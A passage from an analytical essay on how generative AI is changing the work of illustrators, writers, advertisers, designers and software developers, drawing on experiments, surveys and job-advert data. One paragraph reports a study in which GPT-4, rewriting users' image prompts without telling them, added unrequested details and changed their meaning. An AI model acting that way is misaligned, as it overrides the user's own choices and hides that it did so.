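The artists' lead is probably real, but it is small. If the scores follow bell curves with the spreads that Eisenmann and colleagues report, a randomly chosen artist's copy would beat a randomly chosen layperson's about 70% of the time. In the creative task, the artist would win just over 60% of the time. The artists had used AI tools more, but this made little difference to the scores. They were somewhat more likely to name a style in their prompts, which tended to help. Some of the lead may come from effort, since about a fifth of the artists waived the €3.75 fee and presumably took part out of interest.

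Artists and untrained people did equally well at choosing among the four versions. Although choosing is the part of the experiment closest to directing, this is weak evidence against the argument that AI will move creative workers up a level. The test could hardly have detected better judgment, because the four versions were nearly identical, with an average similarity above 0.9, and the "right" choice was whichever one CLIP scored best.

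People produced the best single images in both tasks, and GPT-4o's pictures were more alike than the artists'. Neither difference matters to a client who needs one decent picture.

### What the design left out

The generator was Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, a 2023 model built for speed. Most people who use these tools revise their prompts after seeing the result, but participants could not. Thirty words is also very little. The prompt about the lighthouse keeper uses 16 and still leaves much undecided.

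The score also has little to do with whether a picture is any good. In the creative task, an ugly picture very different from the Mini Cooper scored higher than a handsome one similar to it. Eisenmann and colleagues did check whether people could win by typing random words, and these scored worse on average than real prompts. But there was no client with a purpose, and in the copying task the picture had already been chosen. The experiment therefore measured whether artists can put a picture into words, and hardly tested whether they are better at deciding which picture a book or a campaign needs.

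Another reason for caution is that the co-author who recruited most of the artists also made the eight reference pictures, so the artists may have shared that person's taste and vocabulary.

### Do better models reduce the advantage?

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with a newer generator, but other researchers have compared users across several models. For *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked 1,893 people in December 2023 to make at least ten attempts at copying a picture, and offered a bonus to the best fifth. Some used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others its successor, DALL-E 3.

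The DALL-E 3 users came closer by 0.016 on the same kind of similarity score. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, they got about half of the improvement. The other half came from people writing differently for the better model, with prompts 24% longer. They learned this by trial and error within 25 minutes, without training.

A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without telling them, which reduced the gain by 58%. GPT-4 often added details nobody had asked for or changed a prompt's meaning. Those choices belonged to the user, who in this case knew exactly what the picture should look like.

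Weaker users gained more from the better image model than stronger users, so the gap between them narrowed. Jahani and colleagues had expected this from a simple theoretical model. In it, a person puts in effort until more isn't worthwhile, and reaches a quality of 1 − k/(θs), where θ is the ability of the image model, s is the person's skill and k is how burdensome effort is. Raising θ therefore improves quality more for people with lower s.

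- With an image model of ability 0.5, they reach 0.60 and 0.75.
- With one of ability 1, they reach 0.80 and 0.875.

The gap has halved. But the formula can't give a value above 1, which makes sense for copying because no copy can be better than perfect. The quality of a book cover has no such limit, so the gap doesn't have to close there.

The gap between novices and skilled users has not closed on more complicated jobs. *AtelierEval* (2026) compared 24 novices with 24 skilled prompters on four image models. The tasks included loose briefs, pictures to imitate, and jobs with long lists of requirements, such as a four-panel comic in which the same character has black hair and a blue shirt throughout and the alarm clock is red. The table gives the percentage of requirements that the pictures met, with the newest image model last.

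| Image model | Novices | Skilled prompters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 46.3 | 65.4 | 19.1 |
| Flux.1 Pro | 56.8 | 73.1 | 16.3 |
| GPT Image 1 | 66.4 | 83.5 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 58.2 | 84.9 | 26.7 |

The difference was largest on the newest model, partly because the novices did worse on it than on GPT Image 1. With so few participants, that increase may not mean much, but there is no sign that the lead is shrinking. On tasks with long lists of requirements, novices using GPT Image 1 met 63% of the requirements. Pasting in the brief unchanged would have met 70%, and the skilled prompters met 82%.

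"Skilled" here means experienced with image generators, not trained in art. Participants demonstrated that experience with examples of prompts and pictures. An accountant who had spent a year making AI pictures as a hobby could qualify, but an illustrator who avoids AI would not. The study is therefore good evidence that prompting is a skill, but weak evidence that illustrators have it.

A language model can also supply much of that skill. When GPT-5.2 wrote the prompts from a plain instruction, pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image met 73% of the requirements, which closes more than half of the gap between novices and skilled prompters. The pictures made from GPT-5.2's prompts scored 4.14 out of 5 for looks, against 4.11 for the skilled prompters and 3.11 for the novices. A machine also gave these scores, but its rankings agreed with those of human experts almost as closely as the experts' rankings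 agreed with one another. A client who can't write a good prompt can therefore get a picture that looks as good as a skilled prompter's, if a few missed requirements don't matter.

### When people judge the pictures

In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity* (2025), Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues had 27 artists and 26 untrained people draw by hand, starting from abstract shapes. An image model worked from the same shapes, sometimes with one of the participants' ideas in its prompt. Without knowing who or what had made each picture, 255 people rated the artists' drawings as the most creative, followed by the untrained people's. Adding a human idea to the prompt roughly halved the gap in ratings between the model's pictures and the artists' drawings, and brought the model's pictures level with the untrained people's drawings.

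This is the best evidence in these experiments that deciding what to draw is valuable in itself. The comparison was between an idea from any participant and no idea at all, so it doesn't show that artists have better ideas than other people. The artists also used pencils instead of the generator, so their lead partly reflects their drawing skill.

GPT-4o rated the same pictures, and its ratings did not differ significantly between those by people and those by the model. This matters for *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which relied on a machine judge. The researchers turned 403 award-winning posters, packages, books and other designs into briefs and gave the briefs to six current image models. The judge then scored each result alongside the winning work. Only one model, ArtArk, scored higher overall than the award winners. The researchers published their code under ArtArk's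 name, so that result deserves some suspicion.

All six models, including ArtArk, scored lower than the award winners on originality. This is easier to believe because it goes against the interest of anyone promoting ArtArk. But award winners are at the top of the profession, and they aren't the artists a restaurant would hire to make a poster.

### Fiction

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American writing programmes. The writers and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 famous authors, and readers compared the passages without knowing which were written by AI. The writers also served as expert readers, but never judged their own passages.

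The outcome depended on how the researchers had prepared the AI. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report that expert readers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons when the models worked from a detailed prompt. After the researchers further trained ChatGPT on one author's complete works at a time, the experts preferred the AI passage in 62%. This training removed most of the clichés that had identified the passages as AI-written. It cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the writers would charge for a 100,000-word novel, though that comparison leaves out the labour of turning short passages into a book.

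The 516 general readers had already preferred the quality of the AI's writing when it worked from a prompt alone, and further training widened its lead. They also agreed with one another hardly more than they would have by chance. So the trained writers saw something that most readers missed, but publishers sell mainly to those readers.

In interviews, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that the writers' confidence in their own taste was shaken when they learned which passages they had preferred. Under the moving-up argument, people like these writers would earn a living from that taste.

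### Advertising

Advertisers can measure an ad by counting clicks instead of asking judges to rate it. Most studies that use clicks compare professionals' ads with AI ads, and don't have professionals and amateurs use the same tool.

*The Power of Generative AI in Visual Marketing* (Technical University of Munich, 2024) summarises an early study that tested seven image models, including the one Eisenmann and colleagues used. An AI banner ad got 50% more clicks than a professional stock photo. The image cost about $0.04 with DALL-E 3, compared with $100 from a freelance designer.

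*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing an amateur. A computer scientist with no advertising training chose from ads that language models had written for an imaginary phone. Viewers preferred the chosen ads to human-made ones by 59.1% to 40.9%. The models were newer than GPT-3.5, which had only matched human copywriters in the group's earlier test. However, the 800 viewers were shown only four pairs of ads in total, so one weak human ad could account for much of the lead.

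Professionals do not always gain by adding AI to their own work. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that Lee, Todri and others found that ads made entirely by AI drew up to 19% more clicks than experts' ads, while using AI to modify the experts' designs brought no significant improvement. Telling viewers that AI was used cut clicks by 31.5%. *AI in disguise*, which draws on 16 billion ad impressions, found that AI images beat human-made ones only when they don't look like AI. An experienced art director might be good at spotting the ones that do.

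AI's lead over professional designers may not last either. In a live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company, an AI system's ad had a click rate of 0.98%, against 0.65% for a professional designer's (INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026)). Eighteen months later, the researchers used the same system without retraining it, and its lead shrank from about 50% to 4%, with a click rate of 3.38% against 3.24% for the company's new human-designed campaign. The later test ran during the booking season, when many people probably wanted a trip whatever the picture. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) found essentially no difference between ads made by pairs of people and ads made by a person working with an AI, after showing them nearly five million times on X.

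Testing can also replace some of the judgement that advertisers used to pay for. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a trial of 50 ads, some written by people and others rewritten from those by a model. The six best were all AI variants, and the top one drew 45.1% more engagement than the best human ad. The ad that a program trained on past campaigns had ranked first finished 43rd. The advertiser could find the best ad by showing all 50 to the public and measuring engagement. A publisher commissioning one picture book cannot do that, so it still needs someone to judge which illustrations are right.

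## AI design tools: interface and brand designers

Interface designers make things like booking pages. Brand designers make logos and decide how a company looks wherever customers meet it, from the sign over the door to the packaging. A publisher can judge an illustration by looking at it, but nobody knows whether a booking page works until strangers have tried it, and a logo works only if customers remember it. Both kinds of designer already spent much of their day on direction before generative AI arrived, so if any visual trade is going to move up a level, it should be theirs.

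### One brief from start to finish

Figma, which most interface designers already used, added Figma Make in 2025. It turns a prompt or an existing layout into a working, clickable prototype. Google's Stitch and the start-up Lovable offer similar tools to people who have never used Figma. The best-known companies for logos, pictures and advertisements are Adobe, with its Firefly models, and Canva, which sells mainly to people without design training. Their tools can also turn one advertisement into dozens of versions in different sizes and languages. The companies count their users differently, so any ranking would be a guess, but Figma and Adobe have an advantage because designers already keep their files with them.

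Suppose a ferry company thinks its booking page looks dated and asks a designer for a new one for phones, along with a new logo and a summer campaign. The designer asks for the notes from the company's telephone line and finds that most callers want to know whether their car will fit, or what happens if bad weather cancels the crossing. A language model can sort the notes in minutes, but someone had to think of asking for them.

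She loads the company's colours and typefaces into the tool and asks for a page where passengers choose a route, date and number of people, add a vehicle and pay. A few minutes later she has finished-looking screens that respond when she taps them. But the only vehicle option is a tick box, although deck space depends on a vehicle's length, and there is no screen for a cancelled crossing because she didn't mention one. She asks the tool to fix both and settles the refund rules with the company. Then she watches five passengers use the page and moves the return ticket button because two of them miss it. An engineer connects the page to the real timetable and payment system.

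For the logo, by contrast, the tool returns forty candidates, most of them boats on waves, like other ferry companies' logos. *D&AD has a stark message for creatives* (May, 2026) reports a similar result from researchers for D&AD, a British non-profit that runs design and advertising awards, who typed "ketchup" into a model and got Heinz almost every time. The most typical picture is often the wrong one for a brand, which needs to look unlike its competitors. One creative director interviewed by Adobe gives the client's brief to an AI after his team has had its own ideas, and the team starts again if the AI comes up with any of them. The ferry designer can likewise use her forty candidates as a list of what to avoid.

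For the campaign she approves three headlines and four photographs, and the tool combines them in five sizes and two languages, which makes 120 advertisements. Checking each one for a minute takes two hours. If she skips the check and one in fifty has a fault, such as last year's price, the company publishes two or three faulty ones.

Now suppose the company's owner had typed the prompts himself, picked one of the boats and sent everything to the designer to tidy up. She might work just as many hours, but the owner would already be fond of the boat, nobody would have read the telephone notes, and she would be paid to adjust the spacing. She would be finishing someone else's work instead of directing it, and a list of the tools she used would not show the difference.

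### What Adobe counted

Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (June 2026) describes the effect of AI on creative work as "redistribution rather than replacement". It reports that AI now does much of the brainstorming and final clean-up, while people spend more of their effort in between, on choosing, directing, dealing with clients and answering for the result. This closely matches the argument that AI moves creative workers up a level. Both findings are reassuring for Adobe, which sells design software by subscription and so loses customers if designers disappear and gains them if newcomers take up AI.

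The evidence on hiring is two counts of American job adverts, about half a year apart.

| | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts collected | about 28,000 | about 25,000 |
| Adverts for creative professionals | about 10,500 | about 11,300 |
| Share of these asking for AI skills | 10% | 15% |

Adobe reports the middle row as an 8% rise in creative hiring. But the September adverts came from the job sites Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, while the April ones came from Revelio Labs, a labour-market data company. Adobe says a policy change at Indeed forced the switch. The total number of adverts it collected fell by 11%, while the share it classed as jobs for creative professionals rose from 38% to 45%. Adobe takes this as a sign that employers are again hiring dedicated designers instead of expecting marketing staff to know Photoshop. However, a different source with different categories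 could produce the same shift with no change in hiring. Seasonal differences in hiring between September and April could also affect the comparison.

If the counts are right, about four-fifths of the extra adverts asked for AI skills. Adverts asking for them rose from about 1,050 to 1,700, while the rest rose from about 9,450 to 9,600. In April, 18% of adverts from medium and large companies asked for AI skills, compared with 8% from small businesses and solo employers.

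Adobe also surveyed 1,433 people in the United States and Britain in April 2026. Of these, 606 were creative professionals, and the rest were what Adobe calls creators, a group that includes hobbyists. Among the American professionals, 85% felt positive about AI's effect on brainstorming, and 46% were likely to call AI a threat to their profession. Less than a quarter used generative AI in reviews with colleagues. These answers fit the idea that people still do the judging, but they are little evidence of whether people now do more of it, because Adobe asked only once and has no records of how people's time changed. Adobe acknowledges this and calls redistribution a qualitative pattern.

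The interviews give more detail about what clients buy. An art director may use AI to mock up an advertisement but not to generate people for the final version. In Design Bridge's *Changing reality of entry level roles*, someone at a design agency similarly said that AI helps with ideas and writing but "doesn't touch finished work". At the cheap end of the market, several of Adobe's interviewees were making fewer social media posts because clients now generate their own, which Adobe calls "AI mid", meaning acceptable and unremarkable. Clients seem to be taking this work over from designers, as they did with menus and price lists in the PageMaker era.

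The study of people in training, from October 2025, covers 3,300 people in eleven countries who intended to move into a creative profession within two years. In its American sample, 93% would be switching from another kind of work, 56% had no formal creative education, and 77% considered AI very or extremely important to their plans. Adobe extrapolates to twelve million Americans, about three times the number who now work in creative professions or study for them. Most of them will probably never make the move, but if one in ten did, the newcomers would equal about 30% of everyone now in the trade or studying for it, while Adobe's own best estimate of growth in adverts is 8%. Adobe presents the newcomers as a sign that AI is opening the field, which may be true, but it also means more competition for working designers.

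### Designers' jobs since 2022

D&AD's two reports of 2026 are gloomier, and their main concern is junior staff. For the August report, researchers spoke to 197 creative leaders in 30 countries. The May report gives the total interview time as 82 hours, or about 25 minutes each, which is short for conversations that D&AD calls in-depth. Shutterstock Studios, the production arm of a stock-picture company, sponsored the work. On its page for the *AI & Creativity Report 2026*, D&AD says that AI now does the layouts, first drafts and mock-ups on which juniors used to develop judgement, and sums up the problem as "the work was the training". It wants employers to rebuild junior jobs around critique.

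The report also draws on more than 10,000 entries for D&AD's awards, with figures given in Creative Bloq's *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost*. In 2026, 27.6% of entries declared some use of AI, more than twice the previous year's share. Generative AI featured in 56.2% of those entries but only 44.7% of the winners among them. By these figures, AI-assisted entries that used generative AI won about two-thirds as often as those that didn't. Judges who could see the declaration may have marked generated work down, so this is weaker evidence about quality than it looks.

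D&AD's early-careers report, published on 30 November, has the opposite weakness because it surveyed many beginners but very few practitioners. Of 3,444 students and recent graduates, 43% said the job they had trained for only partly existed in the form they expected, and 65% thought the industry had become harder to enter. More About Advertising's *Creative roles change in the time It takes students to prepare* adds that 64% of practitioners (29 of 45) said AI had significantly changed junior roles at their workplace, though "changed" may mean better or worse.

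Creative Bloq's *Are junior creative roles really disappearing?* (2026) cites figures from the IPA, Britain's advertising trade body, showing that the share of its agencies that had employed graduate trainees in the previous year fell from 56% to 43.4%. A contributor to the same magazine found that 13 of 100 creative job listings were entry-level. The agency heads the magazine interviewed disagreed about the cause. Tyler Berry, co-founder of the design agency YeahNice, blamed the economy more than AI. Jeff Bowerman of the agency Dept said that training juniors takes time and energy that his teams lack at their current pace. Dept has 25 paid interns, and its internship scheme draws around 350 applicants.

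Berry has a point, since beginners outside design are struggling too. Workplace Journal's *Graduate job postings at lowest level since pandemic* (2026) reports that British graduate adverts of all kinds fell about 7% in a year. Marcomm News' *The Creative Industry is losing its Juniors* cites a finding by Lancaster University's Work Foundation that starter vacancies in Britain fell by 49% in a decade, and by 73% in a group of occupations that includes advertising and marketing. More than half of that decade passed before ChatGPT came out.

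A weak economy alone should hurt experienced workers too, but in the United States demand for them has grown. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site, found that adverts for senior jobs in all sectors rose by 14.7% in the year to May 2026, while those for entry-level jobs fell by 7.5%. Senior jobs are only 14% of adverts and entry-level jobs 46%, so employers dropped roughly two entry-level adverts for each senior one they added. Indeed lists remote work, higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI, and gives no separate figure for designers. In technology companies, which employ many interface designers, the senior share of adverts grew by 9 percentage points between 2019 and 2025, mostly at the expense of mid-level rather than entry-level jobs.

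North (2026), in *AI Was Coming for Your Design Job*, cites a Guardian report that British design employment grew by 15% between 2020 and 2025, to 2.27 million. That is about one in fifteen British workers, so the count must include many people who are not graphic or interface designers, and part of the growth came before image generators existed. In the United States, Mediabistro's *The design job market is healing* describes hiring slowly recovering after the technology layoffs while junior roles disappear.

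Pay is rising faster for interface designers than for graphic designers, who do most brand work and already earned far less. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, median US pay for interface designers rose about 6% in 2025, from $98,090. The median for graphic designers rose less than 3%, from $61,300, which was barely more than inflation.

### Repairing

In June 2026 an anonymous designer wrote to an advice column that her work now arrived half-made by AI. Her job was to sort out the type and spacing and "make it look like a human cared". The pay was mostly fine, but she worried because she seldom started anything herself and felt she was getting slower at having ideas. *Design roles are changing* (May, 2026) reports that many readers recognised her description. Dislike of the tools is widespread even among designers who use them. DIGIT Lab's *Four in five designers 81 percent say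 AI dulls creativity* (2026), a British survey for the University of Exeter, found that 94% of creative workers used AI somewhere in their process.

Correcting AI output has become a source of work on freelance platforms. Listings for it on Freelancer.com rose by 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760, and graphic design was the largest category, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, which draws on reporting by the Guardian. On Upwork, the rise was 70% in a year. Some of the increase may reflect a change in wording, since Freelancer.com finds these listings by phrases such as "correct AI", and clients may have become more willing to admit that a picture was made with AI. The count leaves out new design commissions that clients never posted, so we can't tell from it whether repair work makes up for them.

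One client offered the illustrator Todd Van Linda about $500 to fix 13 to 15 generated pictures for a children's book, at an estimated 15 minutes each. At that speed he would have earned over $130 an hour, twice his usual $65. But Nathan McConnell, who repaired a generated tarot deck with many extra fingers, needed two to three hours for each card. At two hours a picture, Van Linda's job, which he turned down, would have paid $17 to $19 an hour. The client's price allowed for fixing the visible faults, but an illustrator also has to redraw whatever they are attached to.

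Repairers also have reason to doubt that this work will last. A graphic designer in Spain told the Guardian that AI would match her at logos and packaging within a year or two. Van Linda no longer takes repair work, and some clients who were unhappy with AI now come to him for drawings by hand.

### Adverts, hours and pay

Job adverts could show whether a design job involves directing work or finishing it, but only if researchers look at the responsibilities as well as the software skills. Adobe tagged adverts that mention AI skills, which an art director and a retoucher may both need. Researchers would need to check whether the person hired will talk to clients, write the brief and be able to reject drafts, or will receive drafts and correct them. Indeed already sorts adverts by responsibilities instead of job titles, and its manual checks agreed with the sorting about 95% of the time. The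 same method would work on design adverts.

How designers spend their working hours would be even better evidence. A designer who directs the work spends time on it before the first version exists, as the ferry designer did with the telephone notes, and can throw that version away, while one who finishes it starts when a file arrives. As models improve, there should be less finishing work because there will be fewer extra fingers to remove, but directing work should remain because just as many owners won't have asked why passengers telephone.

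Pay data are easier to find, but a rise in median pay doesn't always mean that designers are getting raises. If a studio's five designers earn $40,000, $50,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000, their median pay is $60,000. If the studio then lets the $40,000 beginner go, the median rises to $70,000 even though the other four earn the same as before. This could explain some of the recent growth in interface designers' pay.

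Agencies' prices are ambiguous evidence too. D&AD says that 70% of agencies have not changed what they charge, although AI has made them faster, and concludes that clients have taken the gain. If a job that used to need 40 hours at £100 an hour now needs 25, an agency that bills by the hour gets £2,500 instead of £4,000, while one that charges a fixed £4,000 now earns £160 an hour. So D&AD's conclusion holds only if most agencies bill by time or give clients more work for the same fee. D&AD adds that the most successful agencies charge for the decision instead of the delivery, as one would expect directors to do.

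Among freelancers, though, Siddiq and Zhang found that better credentials and reputations gave 10.3% less of an advantage in getting hired by early 2026, according to UCLA Anderson Review. This is consistent with the early Upwork figures. In the jobs most exposed to AI, cheaper workers won 7.9% more contracts. The study covers other trades besides design.

Interface designers in companies have the strongest claim to be directing the work, and some can now build it too. In Watershed's *Three months in code*, a designer describes building something in code that they could not have built a year earlier, and credits years of design experience for knowing what to build. *Craft* (2026), by the start-up investors Designer Fund and Foundation Capital, counts coding and prototyping among the main ways AI is changing design. These designers are taking over work from programmers, as designers once did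 from typesetters. Andy Budd, in Smashing Magazine's *The Bull And Bear Case For Digital Design* (2026), expects this freedom to expose some of them. Designers used to be able to say that a better idea wasn't built because engineers lacked the time, but now they can build it themselves. He thinks many are good at noticing what is wrong, but fewer are good at deciding what should replace it.

Brand designers who freelance for small businesses are in a worse position, because their clients can generate a logo before calling anyone. These designers probably now finish generated work more often than they start designs themselves, at least on cheaper commissions. It is still unknown how many designers mostly start work and how many mostly finish it. Adobe could measure how long its users spend starting files and correcting them, but so far it has published only users' own accounts.

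## Coding agents: software developers

Economists know far more about AI's effects on programmers than on designers, because there are more programmers and much of their work is on GitHub, a public website for storing and sharing code, where anyone can count it.

Suppose the ferry company wants to refund passengers automatically when bad weather cancels a crossing. A developer describes the change in a paragraph and gives it to a coding agent. The agent reads the booking system's code, works out which files to change, writes the new code and some tests, and fixes its errors until the tests pass. It then submits a pull request, a proposed change that somebody can accept or reject. The developer reads it and notices that a passenger who has already switched to a later boat would get both a refund and a free crossing, so she sends it back.

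In late 2026 agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Other programmers have also adopted agents quickly. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026) estimated that 22% to 29% of the 128,018 GitHub projects it examined were already using agents when the tools were a few months old. By October 2026 agents were involved in one in three pull requests on GitHub, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026).

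### The sandwich

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, think that programmers will keep their jobs and that most other professions are even safer. They argue this in four steps in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in AI as Normal Technology in June 2026.

1. Software work has three layers: deciding what to build, executing it (design and coding), and delivering it, which includes testing, releasing, maintaining and answering for it.
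2. AI has already compressed the middle layer.
3. The outer layers resist automation for reasons that better models will not remove.
4. Cheaper software makes people want much more of it, and they still need engineers to produce it, so demand for engineers may rise.

Noah and roon had used the same sandwich for artists, with the machine as the filling.

For the first step, Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on a 2019 study of about 6,000 developers at Microsoft. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2026) summary, the developers spent 15% of a typical day writing or reading code, 14% debugging, 8% running tests and 2% on documentation. If agents did all of this instantly, the other 61% of the work would remain, and a developer could get through 1/0.61, or about 1.6 times as much. If agents eliminated only the writing and reading of code, the figure would be about 1.2. This is Brooks's calculation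 applied to measured hours, and the result varies with the study used. Other studies' estimates of coding time range from 9% to 61% of the working day, which gives limits between 1.1 and 2.6.

There is better evidence for the second step. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through several generations of AI tools. Agents that work alongside a programmer raised lines written by 741% and pull requests by 65%. Releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by only 20% in Wladawsky-Berger's account of the paper and 30% in Narayanan and Kapoor's.

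Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that neither easily replaces the other. With the two kinds of effort weighted equally for illustration, the formula economists generally use gives output as (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A is AI effort and H is human effort. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25.

| AI effort | Human effort | Output |
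|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.51 |

Eight times as much AI effort adds about a quarter to output, and going from eight times to a thousand times adds almost nothing. After that, more output requires more people, and doubling their effort doubles it. Abundant code therefore makes each engineer more valuable, which supports the view that AI moves developers up a level. But the estimate describes tools whose work people were still checking. If an agent could do the checking, it would do some of the work the formula assigns to people, and the formula would not show how much was left for them.

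The argument depends most on its third step. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will make more and more of the decisions. But they argue that once every company can delegate a decision to AI, getting it right gives none of them an advantage, so they compete on harder decisions that AI cannot yet make, and software becomes complicated enough that these never run out. As for delivery, today's AI is too unreliable for a team to release critical software that nobody on the team understands. If that changes, they say, society can still keep people accountable through law and professional norms.

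I find the first of these reasons weaker than the second. There will always be harder decisions, but that doesn't mean people will make them better than a machine does. Chess never ran out of hard positions, yet human partners stopped adding anything to the machine's play. The argument about accountability holds up better, but it is partly a recommendation, since laws and norms can loosen. It also gives little indication of how many engineers will be needed. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator who supervises while the machine does the heavy lifting, and one crane operator does the work of many people.

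Whether there will be enough higher-level work for developers depends on how much demand for software grows. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the amount of software in the world has grown a millionfold, and that a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code, whereas farming lost its workers because people's appetite for food is limited. This contrast is a good reason to expect high demand from businesses, but consumers may have less unmet demand. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps on four large app marketplaces but no increase in total use.

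### Layoffs blamed on AI

Several companies have announced that AI let them dismiss staff. Narayanan and Kapoor found another explanation in every such story they examined about software engineers. They describe three from 2026.

- Block, which makes payment apps, cut 4,000 jobs in February, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, credited AI with making smaller teams possible. The company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist who turned down a 75% raise and left wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity".
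- Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April and also cited AI, but an activist investor had been campaigning for lower costs. Some 150 of the jobs were in one division, which makes augmented-reality products, and covered many different roles. Cuts caused by coding agents would have fallen on programmers across the company.
- Intuit, which sells accounting software, cut 3,000 in May while signing deals with AI companies. The press connected the two, and the chief executive denied it.

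Executives have reason to blame layoffs on AI. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is better received than financial difficulties. Companies have rarely made this claim in filings to New York State, which since March 2025 has asked those giving notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if automation was a cause. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of roughly 25,000 dismissed workers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that companies may under-report automation because the question is ambiguous or because ticking the box is riskier than leaving it blank.

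Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's surveys is less reassuring than they make it sound. Of more than 1,000 executives around the world, only 2% had made large job cuts because of AI they were already using, but 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and another 39% had made smaller ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think hype misled these executives, and they may be right. But a developer whose employer cut her job because it expected an agent to do the work has still lost that job because of AI, whether or not the agent can do it.

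Layoffs are also a poor measure of the effect on employment, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue. Dismissing people costs money and loses what they know about the company's systems, whereas leaving vacancies unfilled costs nothing. If a tenth of a company's developers resign each year and it replaces none, it will have 41% fewer after five years.

### Hiring since 2022

The total number of American programming jobs has held up, but growth has slowed. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) reports that developers made up a larger share of the population in 2025 than in 2021, with average pay of about $148,000. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, tracks "coders", meaning people in any occupation that relies heavily on programming. The number of coders has kept growing since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but by about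 3 percentage points a year less than before. Over three years, that comes to roughly 9% fewer coders than the old trend would have produced.

Technology companies were in trouble at that time anyway, so Crane and Soto calculated how many coders each industry would have if coders had kept the same share of its jobs. If an industry with 1,000 workers, including 100 coders, shrinks to 900 workers, it should still have 90 coders. If it has only 80, the missing ten suggest a change specific to coding. The slowdown of about 3 points remained after this adjustment. In the industries with the most programmers, such as IT services, growth has practically stopped, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the study cannot capture self-employment, and that AI may have led some developers to start their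 own businesses.

Job adverts for software developers fell further than the number of jobs, but they are recovering. On the job site Indeed, developer adverts rose by almost 15% between February 2025 and October 2026, while adverts of all kinds fell by 7%. Tech Times UK reports that developer adverts were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the growth in developer adverts in the year to May 2026.

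Beginners have fared worst. The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up or take over, and software development is in the most exposed group. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The number of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no such gap.

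The most often quoted figure, a relative fall of 16%, comes from an earlier version of the study, which used data up to September 2025 and adjusted statistically for events at individual firms. By the simpler measure the researchers now prefer, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. This is mainly because employers are hiring fewer young people, not because more are being dismissed or resigning. Among developers, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* shows large declines for those aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next age groups and growth in the older ones.

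*Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports similar findings from an analysis of tens of millions of job adverts by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and Girls Who Code, a non-profit that promotes computer science education.

| Adverts for software developers | Early 2022 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share asking for two years' experience or less | 19.3% | 14.1% |
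| Share asking for ten years or more | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Median advertised pay, entry level | about $95,000 | about $114,000 |
| Median advertised pay, senior | $137,000 | $173,000 |

Beginners' share of the adverts shrank by 27%, and the number of adverts for them has fallen by nearly 30% since ChatGPT appeared. Advertised pay rose by 26% for senior jobs and 20% for entry-level jobs, though entry-level pay has slipped since late 2025. Autor and Thompson had predicted that junior programmers would be paid less and that there might be more of them, but so far there are fewer adverts for them, at higher pay. One explanation is that employers now reserve "entry-level" jobs for unusually good beginners. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analysed 9.4 million adverts for all kinds of jobs up to June 2025. It found that employers were changing both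 which junior jobs they advertised and the tasks in those jobs, whereas for senior jobs they mostly changed which jobs they advertised.

### How much of this AI caused

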